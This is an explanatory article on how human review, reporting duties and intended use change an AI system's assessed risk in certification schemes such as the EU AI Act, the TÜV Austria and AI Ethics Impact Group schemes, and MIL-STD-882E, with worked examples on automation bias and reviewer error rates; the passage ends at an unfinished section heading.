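# Human oversight as a risk factor in AI certification: how human involvement, reporting duties and intended use change a system's assessed risk

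## How a human check enters a risk rating

AI certification means formally attesting that an AI system, or the organisation or people behind it, meets stated criteria. Governments, standards bodies and companies run certification programmes, some voluntary and some compulsory. A system that reads brain scans can do much more harm than a spam filter, so many certifiers and regulators first sort systems into risk classes. The class determines how much testing a system needs, who does it and what the system's maker has to report.

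A person's role in the decision is one factor that can change a system's risk class. A model that refuses loan applicants by itself will often be rated riskier than the same model advising a loan officer, because the officer is expected to catch some of its mistakes. How many mistakes officers catch and how many they add is a factual question, and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

### What the class decides

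Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish the certifier, who issues the certificate, from the assessor, who first checks whether the system meets the criteria, a step usually called conformity assessment. A developer can sometimes certify its own system, which creates a conflict of interest, or an outside body can do it. Which applies may depend on the system's risk class. Cihon and colleagues read the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a forerunner of the EU AI Act, as proposing voluntary self-certification for low-risk uses and mandatory outside assessment for high-risk ones. Under the Act itself, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, high-risk systems must meet mandatory requirements and minimal-risk systems face none, so companies have good reason to care how their products are classified.

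A system's risk rating depends on its use as much as on its technology. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue in *AI and Human Oversight* that risk arises only when someone deploys a system to settle a particular question. Malta's government certification programme, launched in 2020, certified each system for one specific use case only. This is why a system's intended purpose matters. It is the use, users and conditions that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) says the system is made for.

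Suppose a bank buys a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. At first, the bank automatically approves everyone above a certain score and refuses the rest, and nobody looks at the files. A year later, the bank has a loan officer make each decision after seeing the model's score and recommendation and reading the application. The bank also starts logging each recommendation alongside the officer's decision.

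The software and its error rate are the same. But a person now nominally has the final say, where before no one was involved. The model's intended purpose is now to support a credit decision rather than make it, and the bank now has a record it could report to a regulator. Any of these changes might alter the model's risk class, depending on the scheme.

### The human as a discount and as a duty

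Kandikatla and Radeljić propose a risk matrix that shows how much human involvement can lower a system's rating. An assessor grades the system on two scales. Model influence is how much weight the system's output carries relative to other evidence, such as an expert's judgement. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong decision could do, allowing for how severe and how probable it is and whether anyone would spot the error in time. A credit decision has high consequence. If the model's output settles it, influence is also high, and the system gets the highest of five risk levels. If a loan officer weighs the output against payslips and a conversation with the applicant, influence might drop to medium, which makes the risk level medium-high. If influence is low, the risk level is medium. Human involvement can therefore lower the rating of a high-consequence system by up to two levels, which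 makes it a *risk factor*, a feature that moves the system into a different class.

Human involvement then enters the same framework a second time, as a requirement that depends on the risk level. At the top level, Kandikatla and Radeljić prescribe a human who keeps primary authority while the system only supports the decision. At medium and medium-high levels, a person must approve outputs before anyone acts on them. At lower levels, the system can run by itself under supervision. Meeting the requirement does not reduce the assessed risk any further.

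A human check can be both a response to a risk rating and a reason to lower it. In their loan example, Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the bank's model high on both scales and so prescribe a loan officer with final authority, who considers exceptional circumstances and can overrule the model. But this officer would also lower the model's influence. If the bank repeated the assessment with the officer in place, the risk level could drop to medium-high, and the prescribed oversight would weaken accordingly. A scheme needs a rule about whether the assessor grades influence before or after adding the officer. Otherwise, the officer can count both as the required oversight and as a reason to require less of it.

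The distinction matters most when the officer checks poorly. If oversight is only a requirement, the model has still gone through the full tests of its class. If the officer's presence put the model in a lower class, the tests were lighter too, and the bank has less protection against mistakes the officer misses. Human oversight has both roles in the EU AI Act. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) lists it among the obligations on high-risk systems, while *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes an exemption for some systems that do not significantly influence human decisions.

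Reporting duties are obligations to register or publish facts about a system, or to notify others of them. They mostly follow from the system's risk class or come with the certificate. For example, Malta's programme usually required a "forensic node", a component that logs the system's activity and is physically located within Maltese jurisdiction. The terms of service also had to explain to users how the system complied with the national ethics framework.

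Reporting can also be a condition of an exemption. If the bank argues that its model only advises and the regulator agrees to leave it out of the strict class, the bank has to write down its reasoning or enter the model on a public register. Under a scored scheme, reporting may also lower the risk score, if the questionnaire subtracts points when a bank publishes a description of its model or keeps a log of overrides (a person's decisions to depart from the system's output). This use of reporting is the hardest to justify as a measure of risk, because a published description does not correct wrong refusals, although it may help refused applicants and auditors find some.

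### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer signs every approval and refusal. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, the bank's model sends out decisions, and a supervisor with a dashboard can stop it.

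In practice, the terms are used more loosely. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* recognise human in the loop, human on the loop and a third arrangement, human in command. According to *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, the guidelines define human in the loop as a *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle, which is much weaker than a duty to approve every decision. A label can also overstate how much human oversight a system has. Human Rights Watch classed some on-the-loop robotic weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited.

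One reason supervision may achieve little is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an early experiment that measured this bias directly. In it, 80 students completed a simple flight simulation with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, each of which required pressing a particular button. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct.

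The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students working without one missed 0.18 (3%). On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (about 65%). The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right on the remaining 88 events. The aid therefore improved the students' overall performance but made them much worse at noticing its errors, which is what a reviewer is there to do.

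In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify reduced the errors. Teaching students about the bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change how many events they missed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in a related simulator trial shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though they said afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

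For systems that only make recommendations, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, advises presuming automation by default where staff rely heavily on those recommendations. The system should then be treated as if it were operating autonomously. On that view, if a bank's officers accept nearly everything its model suggests, the model is in effect still making the decisions.

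### The arithmetic of a check

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something has gone wrong. An overseer can miss a real fault, and can also react to one that is not there. For a yes/no decision, this comes down to three numbers:

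- *e* is the share of cases in which the system's output is wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of *right* outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

After the review, errors come from two places. Some are wrong outputs that the reviewer let stand, which make up e(1 − d) of all cases. The others are right outputs that the reviewer spoiled, which make up (1 − e)f. Adding them gives:

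error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this total is smaller than *e*, the error rate with no reviewer at all. That happens when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, so when ed is greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

Suppose the bank's officers correct 40% of the model's wrong outputs and wrongly overturn 2% of its right ones. Both figures are invented for illustration, though the 40% is fairly close to the result of Skitka's experiment, where the students resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions. The later cases use real values. The table shows 10,000 applications going through the review, first with a mediocre model and then with a good one.

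| Out of 10,000 applications | Model wrong in 10% of cases | Model wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs the officers correct | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs left standing | 600 | 60 |
| Right outputs wrongly overturned | 180 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 780 (7.8%) | 258 (2.58%) |

With the mediocre model, review lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.8%. With the good model, the same officers, working just as well, raise it from 1% to 2.58%, because there are only 100 wrong answers for them to fix and 9,900 right ones they could spoil. The ratio d/f is 20 in both columns, but the threshold it must exceed, (1 − e)/e, rises from 9 to 99. Review by these officers reduces errors only when the model errs in more than about 4.8% of cases. A scheme that gives every system the same credit for having a reviewer would therefore give some banks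 credit for review that makes their decisions worse.

A bank cannot tell from a count of overrides which side of the break-even point it is on. The officers reviewing the good model overturn 238 outputs, and 198 of those overrides are mistakes. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking the error detection rate alongside override frequency, and planting simulated anomalies to see how accurately operators respond. The bank can estimate *d* from planted errors, but to estimate *f* it also needs cases in which it knows the model was right. The same checklist warns against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. This is in tension with the arithmetic, because a reviewer has the most to correct on such error-prone systems.

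### Where the simple formula bends

The worked example assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same when the model improves, but they probably change, because people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote among seven students increased the misses, because when each member of a group is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong more often as the group grows. Specialists can have the same problem. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes cancers that readers of mammograms found when half the cases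 had cancer but missed when 1% did.

Neither task involved checking an AI system's output, so applying their results to loan officers is an inference. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* supports this inference, noting that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. *d* could also fall because checking takes time, and a reviewer who rarely finds errors has less reason to spend it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs minutes of checking against the consequences of a missed error. In Lijo's example, the reviewer would catch about 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong and about 15% when 1% are wrong, and would stop checking when fewer than 0.85% are wrong. Lijo tested parts of the model, but only on AI reviewers, so it remains a prediction about people.

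In Epping and colleagues' data, false alarms fell along with *d* as the cancerous cells became rarer. A lower *f* helps the reviewer, but it would have to fall a long way. If the officers caught only 20% of the errors of a model that is wrong 1% of the time, they would have to overturn fewer than about one in 500 of its right answers to do more good than harm.

The example also treats all errors as equally bad, but lending to someone who defaults and turning away someone who would have repaid cause different losses, which fall on different people. With the good model, the officers fix 40 errors and add 198, so review still reduces the total loss if the errors they fix are, on average, at least about five times as costly as the ones they add. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that also includes the cost of the officers' time.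 Under this rule, review lowers the expected loss only if it reduces the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. For the mediocre model, the reduction is 2.2 percentage points, so if a wrong decision costs the bank €1,000, it should pay no more than €22 to have an officer review a file.

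## Two voluntary certification schemes that count the human differently

Two voluntary schemes, proposed in 2020 and 2021, treat human review differently. In the first, having a human reviewer can lower a system's risk class. The second does not change the class for human review, but audits the human supervision separately.

### The Krafft-Zweig matrix

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposes an AI ethics label inspired by the energy-efficiency label. The German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group. The label grades a system from A to G on six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The grades do not depend on how the system is used. Software that predicts reoffending would get the same grades whether it was used in parole hearings or to plan support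 for released prisoners.

The grades a system needs depend on how it is used. To set them, the group adopted a risk matrix that the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had proposed in 2019. One axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers damage to fundamental rights, the number of people affected and effects on society as a whole. The group warns against just multiplying damage by probability, because that would equate going out without an umbrella before a storm with a nuclear accident.

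The other axis is dependence on the decision, or how hard it is for affected people to avoid the harm. It has three main parts:

- *Control* is whether a person stands between the system's output and its effect. "Meaningful human interaction" lowers dependence. The group's example is an online shop, where customers choose whether to buy what the system recommends.
- *Switchability* is whether people can use a different system or avoid the algorithmic decision altogether.
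- *Redress* is whether they can challenge or correct a decision, and how long that takes.

The same recommendation algorithm therefore carries little risk when it picks clothing adverts but high risk when it controls access to medicines. Together, the axes give five classes.

| Class | What it demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | No ethics rating. In doubtful cases, someone analyses the system afterwards. |
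| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside as a black box, and an explanation of how it fits into the decision process. |
| 2 | Disclosure of the input data, the training data and the values the system applies. Authorities must be able to recalculate its quality measures. |
| 3 | Scrutiny of the data and the learning method. The system may make only decisions that people can understand and experts can verify in reasonable time. |
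| 4 | No AI at all. The example is autonomous weapons. |

The group expected most systems to fall into class 0. It set no numerical borders between the classes and left regulators to decide which uses belong in each. A developer whose system falls into class 4 can redesign it to reduce the harm or the dependence until it fits class 3. Control is part of dependence, so adding a human check could in principle turn a prohibited use into a permitted one.

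### TÜV Austria's criticality levels

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, developed its scheme with the Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) assigns each system a criticality level from 1 to 4, based on how severe the consequences of its failure would be. The assessor considers dimensions including injury, confidentiality, privacy, the environment and ethics, and the worst one sets the level. A system that cannot physically hurt anyone still reaches level 3 if manipulated data could have severe financial consequences.

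The catalogue has about 200 requirements, and a system must meet all those at its own level and below, so the audit is more demanding at higher levels. At level 2, for example, the developers have to test the system in the field on entirely new data. From level 3, an independent third party has to supervise that test. This supervision was still theoretical in 2021, because the company certified only levels 1 and 2. It also certified only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Winter and colleagues thought higher levels needed more research and field experience.

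No level's definition mentions a human reviewer. "Human Supervision" is instead one of the ethics topics that auditors examine, so it is a requirement, not a risk factor. Similarly, *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) lists human oversight first among its general requirements for all systems, and the risk level affects only how rigorously a developer has to fulfil it.

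An audit begins when the developers receive a list of requirements and check their own system for gaps. They then agree on the scope of the certification with the auditors. The auditors review the documentation, interview the people responsible for each process and inspect technical records such as test reports and measurement results. Their report classifies each failure as substantial or non-substantial. A system that passes gets a certificate for three years, with a monitoring audit every year and after major changes. The certificate covers the model as it stood at the audit, so even small updates need a follow-up.

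### A CV-ranking tool with and without a recruiter

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. A tool ranks the CVs, invites the top 20 applicants to interview and rejects the rest. The employer could instead have a recruiter look at the ranking and decide whom to invite. The table shows the rating the tool would plausibly get under each scheme. These ratings are based on an interpretation of the published criteria, and another assessor might well choose a neighbouring class.

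| Arrangement | AI Ethics Impact Group | TÜV Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Tool decides, applicants know about it | Class 2 | Level 2 |
| Recruiter decides, applicants know about the tool | Class 1 | Level 2 |
| Recruiter decides, applicants do not know about the tool | Class 3 | Level 2 |

On the Krafft-Zweig matrix, the potential harm is considerable. The group cites the fair assessment of job applications as an example of a decision that affects many people, and a biased ranking could violate their right to equal treatment. Dependence is also high, since applicants cannot choose a different tool for this vacancy and may have no way to challenge the result. If a recruiter really makes the decision, control improves but switchability and redress do not, so lowering the system's risk by one class seems reasonable.

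That drop matters to the applicants because in class 2 the employer has to disclose the data and let authorities recalculate how well the tool works, while in class 1 it has to provide only the testing interface and the explanation. Having a recruiter involved might also let the employer avoid an outside assessment. The group suggests that regulators could require at least a B on every value in class 2. It tentatively thinks that grades A to D need an independent assessor, while a manufacturer can declare grades E to G itself. If regulators accepted an E in class 1, the employer could rely on the manufacturer's declaration.

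The last row of the table comes from a separate rule, which puts systems in Class 3 if they operate without the knowledge of the people affected, even when a recruiter is involved. Telling applicants about the tool therefore lowers its class, so the reporting duty acts as a risk factor. Lowering the class for this is easier to defend than awarding points for publishing a description of a model, because applicants cannot avoid or contest a tool they don't know about.

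TÜV Austria's result is the same in every row. Level 1 is for systems with no ethical or privacy concerns, which rules out a tool that sorts people by their personal data. Level 2 allows for limited, non-permanent harm, which seems to fit a missed interview. The fit is imperfect because level 2 lists ethical violations "without identifiable harm to actual persons", and a rejected applicant is an actual person. But level 3 covers much more serious harm, including death, lifelong restriction and severe financial consequences. In 2021, an auditor who chose level 3 would have had to reject the tool, whether or not a recruiter was involved.

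### Rewarding good reviewers or guarding against weak ones

The argument for a discount is that people's exposure to harm varies with how much a human is involved. If the recruiter reads every CV and ignores the ranking when it looks wrong, a bad ranking does applicants much less harm than if the tool rejects them directly. A scheme that rates both arrangements alike gives the employer no credit for the safer one. It may also impose heavy duties on systems whose suggestions people can easily ignore.

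This argument works best for the online shop. The shopper is the person affected, knows what they want and can decline to buy. The recruiter works for the employer, and the applicant has no say in how carefully the recruiter reads. The group's definition of control covers both situations, although the applicant has much weaker protection than the shopper.

A ranking also limits which errors a recruiter can correct. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 500 CVs can remove unsuitable people from the shortlist. However good their judgement is, they cannot correct any wrong rejections among the other 450, even though they formally make every decision.

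TÜV Austria's approach avoids this problem, because an employer cannot lower the level by adding a reviewer who does nothing. However, a good reviewer does not lower it either. A medical system whose failure could kill someone was outside the scheme in 2021, no matter how closely doctors supervised it. An employer could still argue that a failure of the CV tool has mild consequences because the recruiter would notice it, which would let human review lower the level after all. To prevent that, the auditor has to judge the severity of each failure as if nobody caught it.

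### Proof that the human check works

The AI Ethics Impact Group gives no test for whether human interaction is "meaningful". The closest requirement is the class 1 duty to explain how the system fits into the decision process, which applies only after the system has been classified. If a human check lowers a system to class 0, the group requires no explanation.

The group is stricter about the label itself. It rejects averaging, in which a good mark on one indicator makes up for a bad one on another, and prefers minimum requirements. It gives the example of a developer who checks a system for bias but does nothing about the bias found, which has the same effect as not checking. By the same reasoning, having a recruiter who looks at every ranking but corrects none should not reduce a system's assessed risk.

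TÜV Austria at least sends auditors to examine human supervision, but outsiders cannot see what evidence they require because the full catalogue is private. Winter and colleagues write that it is often more constructive to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. An auditor who does this could confirm that a recruiter signs off each shortlist without learning whether the recruiter ever improves one. The employer could also double the recruiter's workload without changing the model, and auditors might not find out until the next yearly audit.

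The company's standards for models are much more exact. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the catalogue, which requires a model to pass a statistical test on independently sampled data. In one example, a model must exceed 90% accuracy and gets 94% of its test cases right. That result passes at the usual 5% significance level with 200 test cases but not with 100, because a smaller sample makes it more likely that the model was just lucky.

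Schweighofer and colleagues say it is impossible to set a threshold for "user controllability", a person's ability to intervene in time, and call for a qualitative evaluation. That may be fair for the ability to intervene, but an auditor could measure whether the recruiter intervenes correctly, using the same mix of planted errors and known right answers that would work for the bank's loan officers. A discount would be much easier to justify if the employer had to pass such a test first and repeat it whenever the model or the workload changed.

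The *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022), a draft from the non-profit Responsible AI Institute that uses hiring as its example, scores a system on how much "human support" it has. Full support for all aspects of the system scores 5 points, some support for all aspects scores 3, and none scores 0. The institute assumes that fully automated systems are riskier. It asks for documentation showing where the human support is and how much there is, but not for error rates, so a CV tool could gain three points from a recruiter who accepts every ranking.

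Those points would rarely decide the outcome. The institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022) requires a system to earn at least half the available points in each of six dimensions, and the total then sets its level, from Certified up to Platinum. There are 89 questions worth three or five points each, so this question accounts for less than 2% of the total. It could still lift a borderline system from Silver to Gold, or offset a weak answer about bias testing.

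### What became of the schemes

The AI Ethics Impact Group presented its label as unfinished and said its example criteria were not detailed enough for direct use. It wanted European standards bodies to complete the work and the European Commission to give the label a legal status like the energy label's. It also objected to the Commission's early plan to divide AI into only high and low risk, and asked for four or five levels. The EU AI Act has four risk levels but no graded label.

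*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) reports several pilot projects of TÜV Austria's scheme and describes its certificate as the only one on the market that covered the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. The company has since audited several AI systems in production, and in 2023 it helped found a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, to offer more audits. Typical failings include test data that overlaps with training data, and systems trained only on data from German-speaking countries but intended for sale across Europe. Some developers had not considered how the AI Act would classify their system.

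TÜV AUSTRIA still offers the certificate, which remains limited to supervised learning. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that the scheme is not accredited and does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires for high-risk systems. A certified CV tool would therefore still need that assessment.

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, researchers in Graz tried to certify an existing system themselves in light of the Act. They could not use TÜV Austria's catalogue because the company has not published all of it, so they used Fraunhofer IAIS's *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of more than 160 pages from a German research institute. They tested the emotion-recognition software in an art installation, where a film about a riot changes course depending on the viewer's facial expression.

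The catalogue was thorough but slow to work through, and some of its questions were near-duplicates. It relied on documentation rather than direct inspection of the code. The developers had moved on years earlier, so nobody could fill the gaps in the documentation. The attempt ended without a positive result. The researchers judged that the software could pass on reliability with better testing and documentation, but that it was far from passing on fairness.

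Fraunhofer's catalogue treats "autonomy and control" as a separate risk dimension. The researchers rated the installation as medium risk on this dimension because the film temporarily influences viewers' perception. They chose only reliability and fairness for detailed analysis, so their trial did not test how well the catalogue's questions about human control work in practice.

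## The US military safety standard that ranks software by its autonomy

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), covers defence equipment from design to disposal. It offers a partial test of the "meaningful" human interaction that the Krafft-Zweig matrix leaves undefined. The test is whether a person would have the time and the independent means to prevent an accident.

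### From hazard to test plan

An engineer first rates the severity of the accident a hazard could cause. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, permanently and totally disable them, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could permanently but partially disable someone, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make people miss days of work or cost at least $100,000, and negligible if it would do less damage than that. Each level also has a criterion for environmental damage.

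The engineer then puts each software function that could contribute to the hazard into one of five control categories.

| Control category | The software's part in the hazard |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It controls hazardous equipment, and nobody and nothing else could detect a fault and step in before the accident. |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls hazardous equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. Or it displays information that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident. |
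| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a person or another device must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions. Either way, redundant and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition. |
| 4. Influential | It gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act to prevent an accident. |
| 5. No safety impact | It neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies information that matters for safety. |

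Crossing the category with the severity gives the software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index fixes the *level of rigor*, which is the minimum analysis and testing the software needs.

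| Index | Required tasks | Risk recorded if the tasks are not done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

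The index determines how much work developers must do to show that software is safe, but it does not rate the software's risk. Software with an index of 1 requires the most work, though it may turn out to be very safe. If the developers skip some of that work, the program manager must either pay for it or seek formal acceptance of the risk in the last column. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, unlike in the Responsible AI Institute's questionnaire.

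### Time and independent means

Software with a human on the loop is semi-autonomous only if the design allows time for "predetermined safe detection and intervention". This means the designers must have worked out in advance how someone or something would notice a fault and what would happen next. If the accident would happen before anyone could react, the software is autonomous, even if operators are watching it.

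Semi-autonomous displays also depend on timing. The standard's note on them assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs. It presumably means the reverse, because read literally, the operator would never have time to spare.

Requiring human involvement does not by itself put software in a low category. Software whose commands a person must complete belongs in category 3 only if it also has redundant, independent safeguards. Software does not meet that definition if an operator's approval of each command is the only thing that can stop a bad one.

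The standard does not specify what makes a safeguard independent. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) suggests six tests for redundant controllers, which can be human. The controllers must receive data from different sources, make their own decisions and take their own actions. They must also be built by separate teams or processes, operate independently and fail independently.

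Tran and colleagues apply the categories to a car's braking functions. They put adaptive cruise control, which slows the car when the vehicle in front slows, in category 2 because the driver can see the road and brake. Automatic emergency braking goes in category 1, because it has to work when the driver has not reacted. It is the same driver in the same seat, but only the cruise control gets credit for them. (The car industry's controllability ratings ask a related question, which is how easily a driver could avoid the harm.)

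The credit for cruise control is weakly supported. Tran and colleagues treat the driver as independent because drivers are *required* to keep watching the vehicle in front, but they give no evidence of how often drivers do so.

### A pressure valve in three designs

Suppose a factory heats liquid in a sealed vessel. If the pressure gets too high, a valve has to open or the vessel will burst and could kill a worker, so the hazard is catastrophic. The factory considers three designs:

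- *Acts alone.* The software reads a pressure sensor and opens the valve. If it fails, the vessel bursts within seconds and nothing else can relieve the pressure.
- *Warns.* The software sounds an alarm, and an operator must immediately open the valve by hand. The operator has enough time to do this, but relies on the alarm.
- *Advises.* The software recommends a valve setting. The operator also has a mechanical gauge, a separate pressure switch cuts the heat, and a spring-loaded valve opens by itself if the pressure keeps rising.

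| Design | Category | Index | Tasks, besides in-depth safety testing | Risk recorded if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 1 | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Warns | 2 | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Advises | 3 | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design | Serious |

Replacing automatic control with an alarm and an operator lowers the category but not the index, so the developers save no work. This seems right, because if the alarm fails, the operator may not know to act.

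Including an operator reduces the required safety work when the worst outcome is less severe. If a burst could injure several people badly enough to need hospital treatment but could not kill or totally disable anyone, the three designs would have indexes of 1, 2 and 3. The developers could then skip the code analysis for the warning design because it includes an operator.

The advisory design has a lower index largely because of the pressure switch and the spring-loaded valve. Without them, the operator would have only the advice and the gauge, which are hard to describe as several independent safeguards, so the software would probably move back to category 2. This fits the standard's general ranking of safety measures, which puts removing the hazard first, followed by changing the design, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective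 equipment. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

### Why control stands in for a failure rate

For hardware, the standard combines severity with the probability of an accident. Engineers can often estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps. Software is usually written for one application, and it fails when it meets conditions its developers handled wrongly, not because it wears out. The standard therefore treats the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. Instead, it requires more checking when more depends on the software.

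The control category is a crude guide to *d* (errors corrected) in the first section's arithmetic. It does not account for the error rate *e* or for *f* (correct outputs wrongly overturned).

Leaving out *f* often does little harm, because opening a relief valve unnecessarily may only interrupt production. But if the vessel contains toxic gas, venting it after a false alarm could injure people. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes a way to cover such cases. Mutuel works in the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which supplements traditional hazard analysis with system theoretic process analysis. Analysts using this method look for four ways in which an action by a person or a machine could create a hazard: it doesn't happen when it should, it happens when it shouldn't, it comes at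 the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Machine learning weakens the case against using probabilities, because developers can measure a trained model's error rate on thousands of new examples, as TÜV Austria's scheme requires. Slides from NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation systems command, likewise call for a defined likelihood of success when AI performs critical tasks.

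But such tests are much better at showing that a model is fairly reliable than that it is extremely reliable. The standard generally treats an accident as "improbable" if its probability is below one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less often than that, developers would need about three million independent test cases with no failures. The result would also hold only for conditions like those tested. For a valve that could kill someone, it still makes sense to ask what happens when the model is wrong.

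The prescribed tasks are a worse fit for learned models. Reviewing ordinary control code line by line can reveal a wrong threshold or a missing condition, but reading a neural network's code reveals much less because its behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned in training. Code analysis is the only task that separates index 1 from index 2, so index 1, the strictest level, may add little assurance for a learned model.

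### Whether the operator is a safeguard

Tran and colleagues found little guidance in the standard or its supporting handbooks on how to assign a category. Two engineers could therefore disagree about the same operator, and the category they choose affects the project's cost.

Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, proposes checking the category by calculating the probability of an accident. The calculation uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. It assumes that the software always fails, each hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000 times, and an operator errs once in 1,000. If an operator is the only safeguard, the accident probability is one in 1,000. With two independent hardware safeguards, it is one in 100 million.

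Both designs fit the definition of category 2, although by Smith's own figures one is 100,000 times more likely than the other to end in an accident. Putting them in the same category therefore gives the operator too much credit.

The figure of one error in 1,000 is also an assumption. If the factory's operator did as badly when the alarm failed as Skitka's students did when their aid stayed silent, the probability of an accident would be 0.41, about 400 times Smith's figure. Smith treats any probability between one in 1,000 and certainty as borderline between categories 1 and 2. Trained operators may well do better than students, but an engineer would need to measure that before using the lower figure.

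Smith also points out that adding "operator verification" could lower the category and save money on tasks such as code analysis. This is a fair trade if the operator catches the faults that the analysis would have found, but otherwise the project loses a safeguard without replacing it.

An operator who relies on a model's output is a particularly weak safeguard. Suppose the factory's alarm uses a model that predicts a burst from vibrations, and the operator sees only "normal" or "danger". When the model wrongly shows "normal", the operator has no reason to act, so the operator's chance of failing is close to 100%. Multiplying the software's failure rate by an operator's usual error rate would therefore be a mistake. The arrangement still fits category 2, which expressly includes displays whose failure would allow an accident, and for a critical hazard it would get the lower index.

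Giving the operator a mechanical gauge would satisfy the first of Tran and colleagues' six tests, because the gauge and the model use different data. It would not ensure that the operator decides independently, since the students in Skitka's study often followed the aid even though their instruments were correct.

An optional appendix to the standard helps engineers rate software defects that remain after the tasks. A defect that could lead directly to a catastrophic or critical accident is a High risk. It is Serious if one independent interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action) or human action could still prevent the accident, Medium if two could, and Low if three could. The same operator can therefore reduce both the amount of testing and the rating of the defects that testing finds. The appendix counts a human action the same as an interlock, even though the main text ranks engineered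 features above warnings and training.

### AI guidance and the missing revision F

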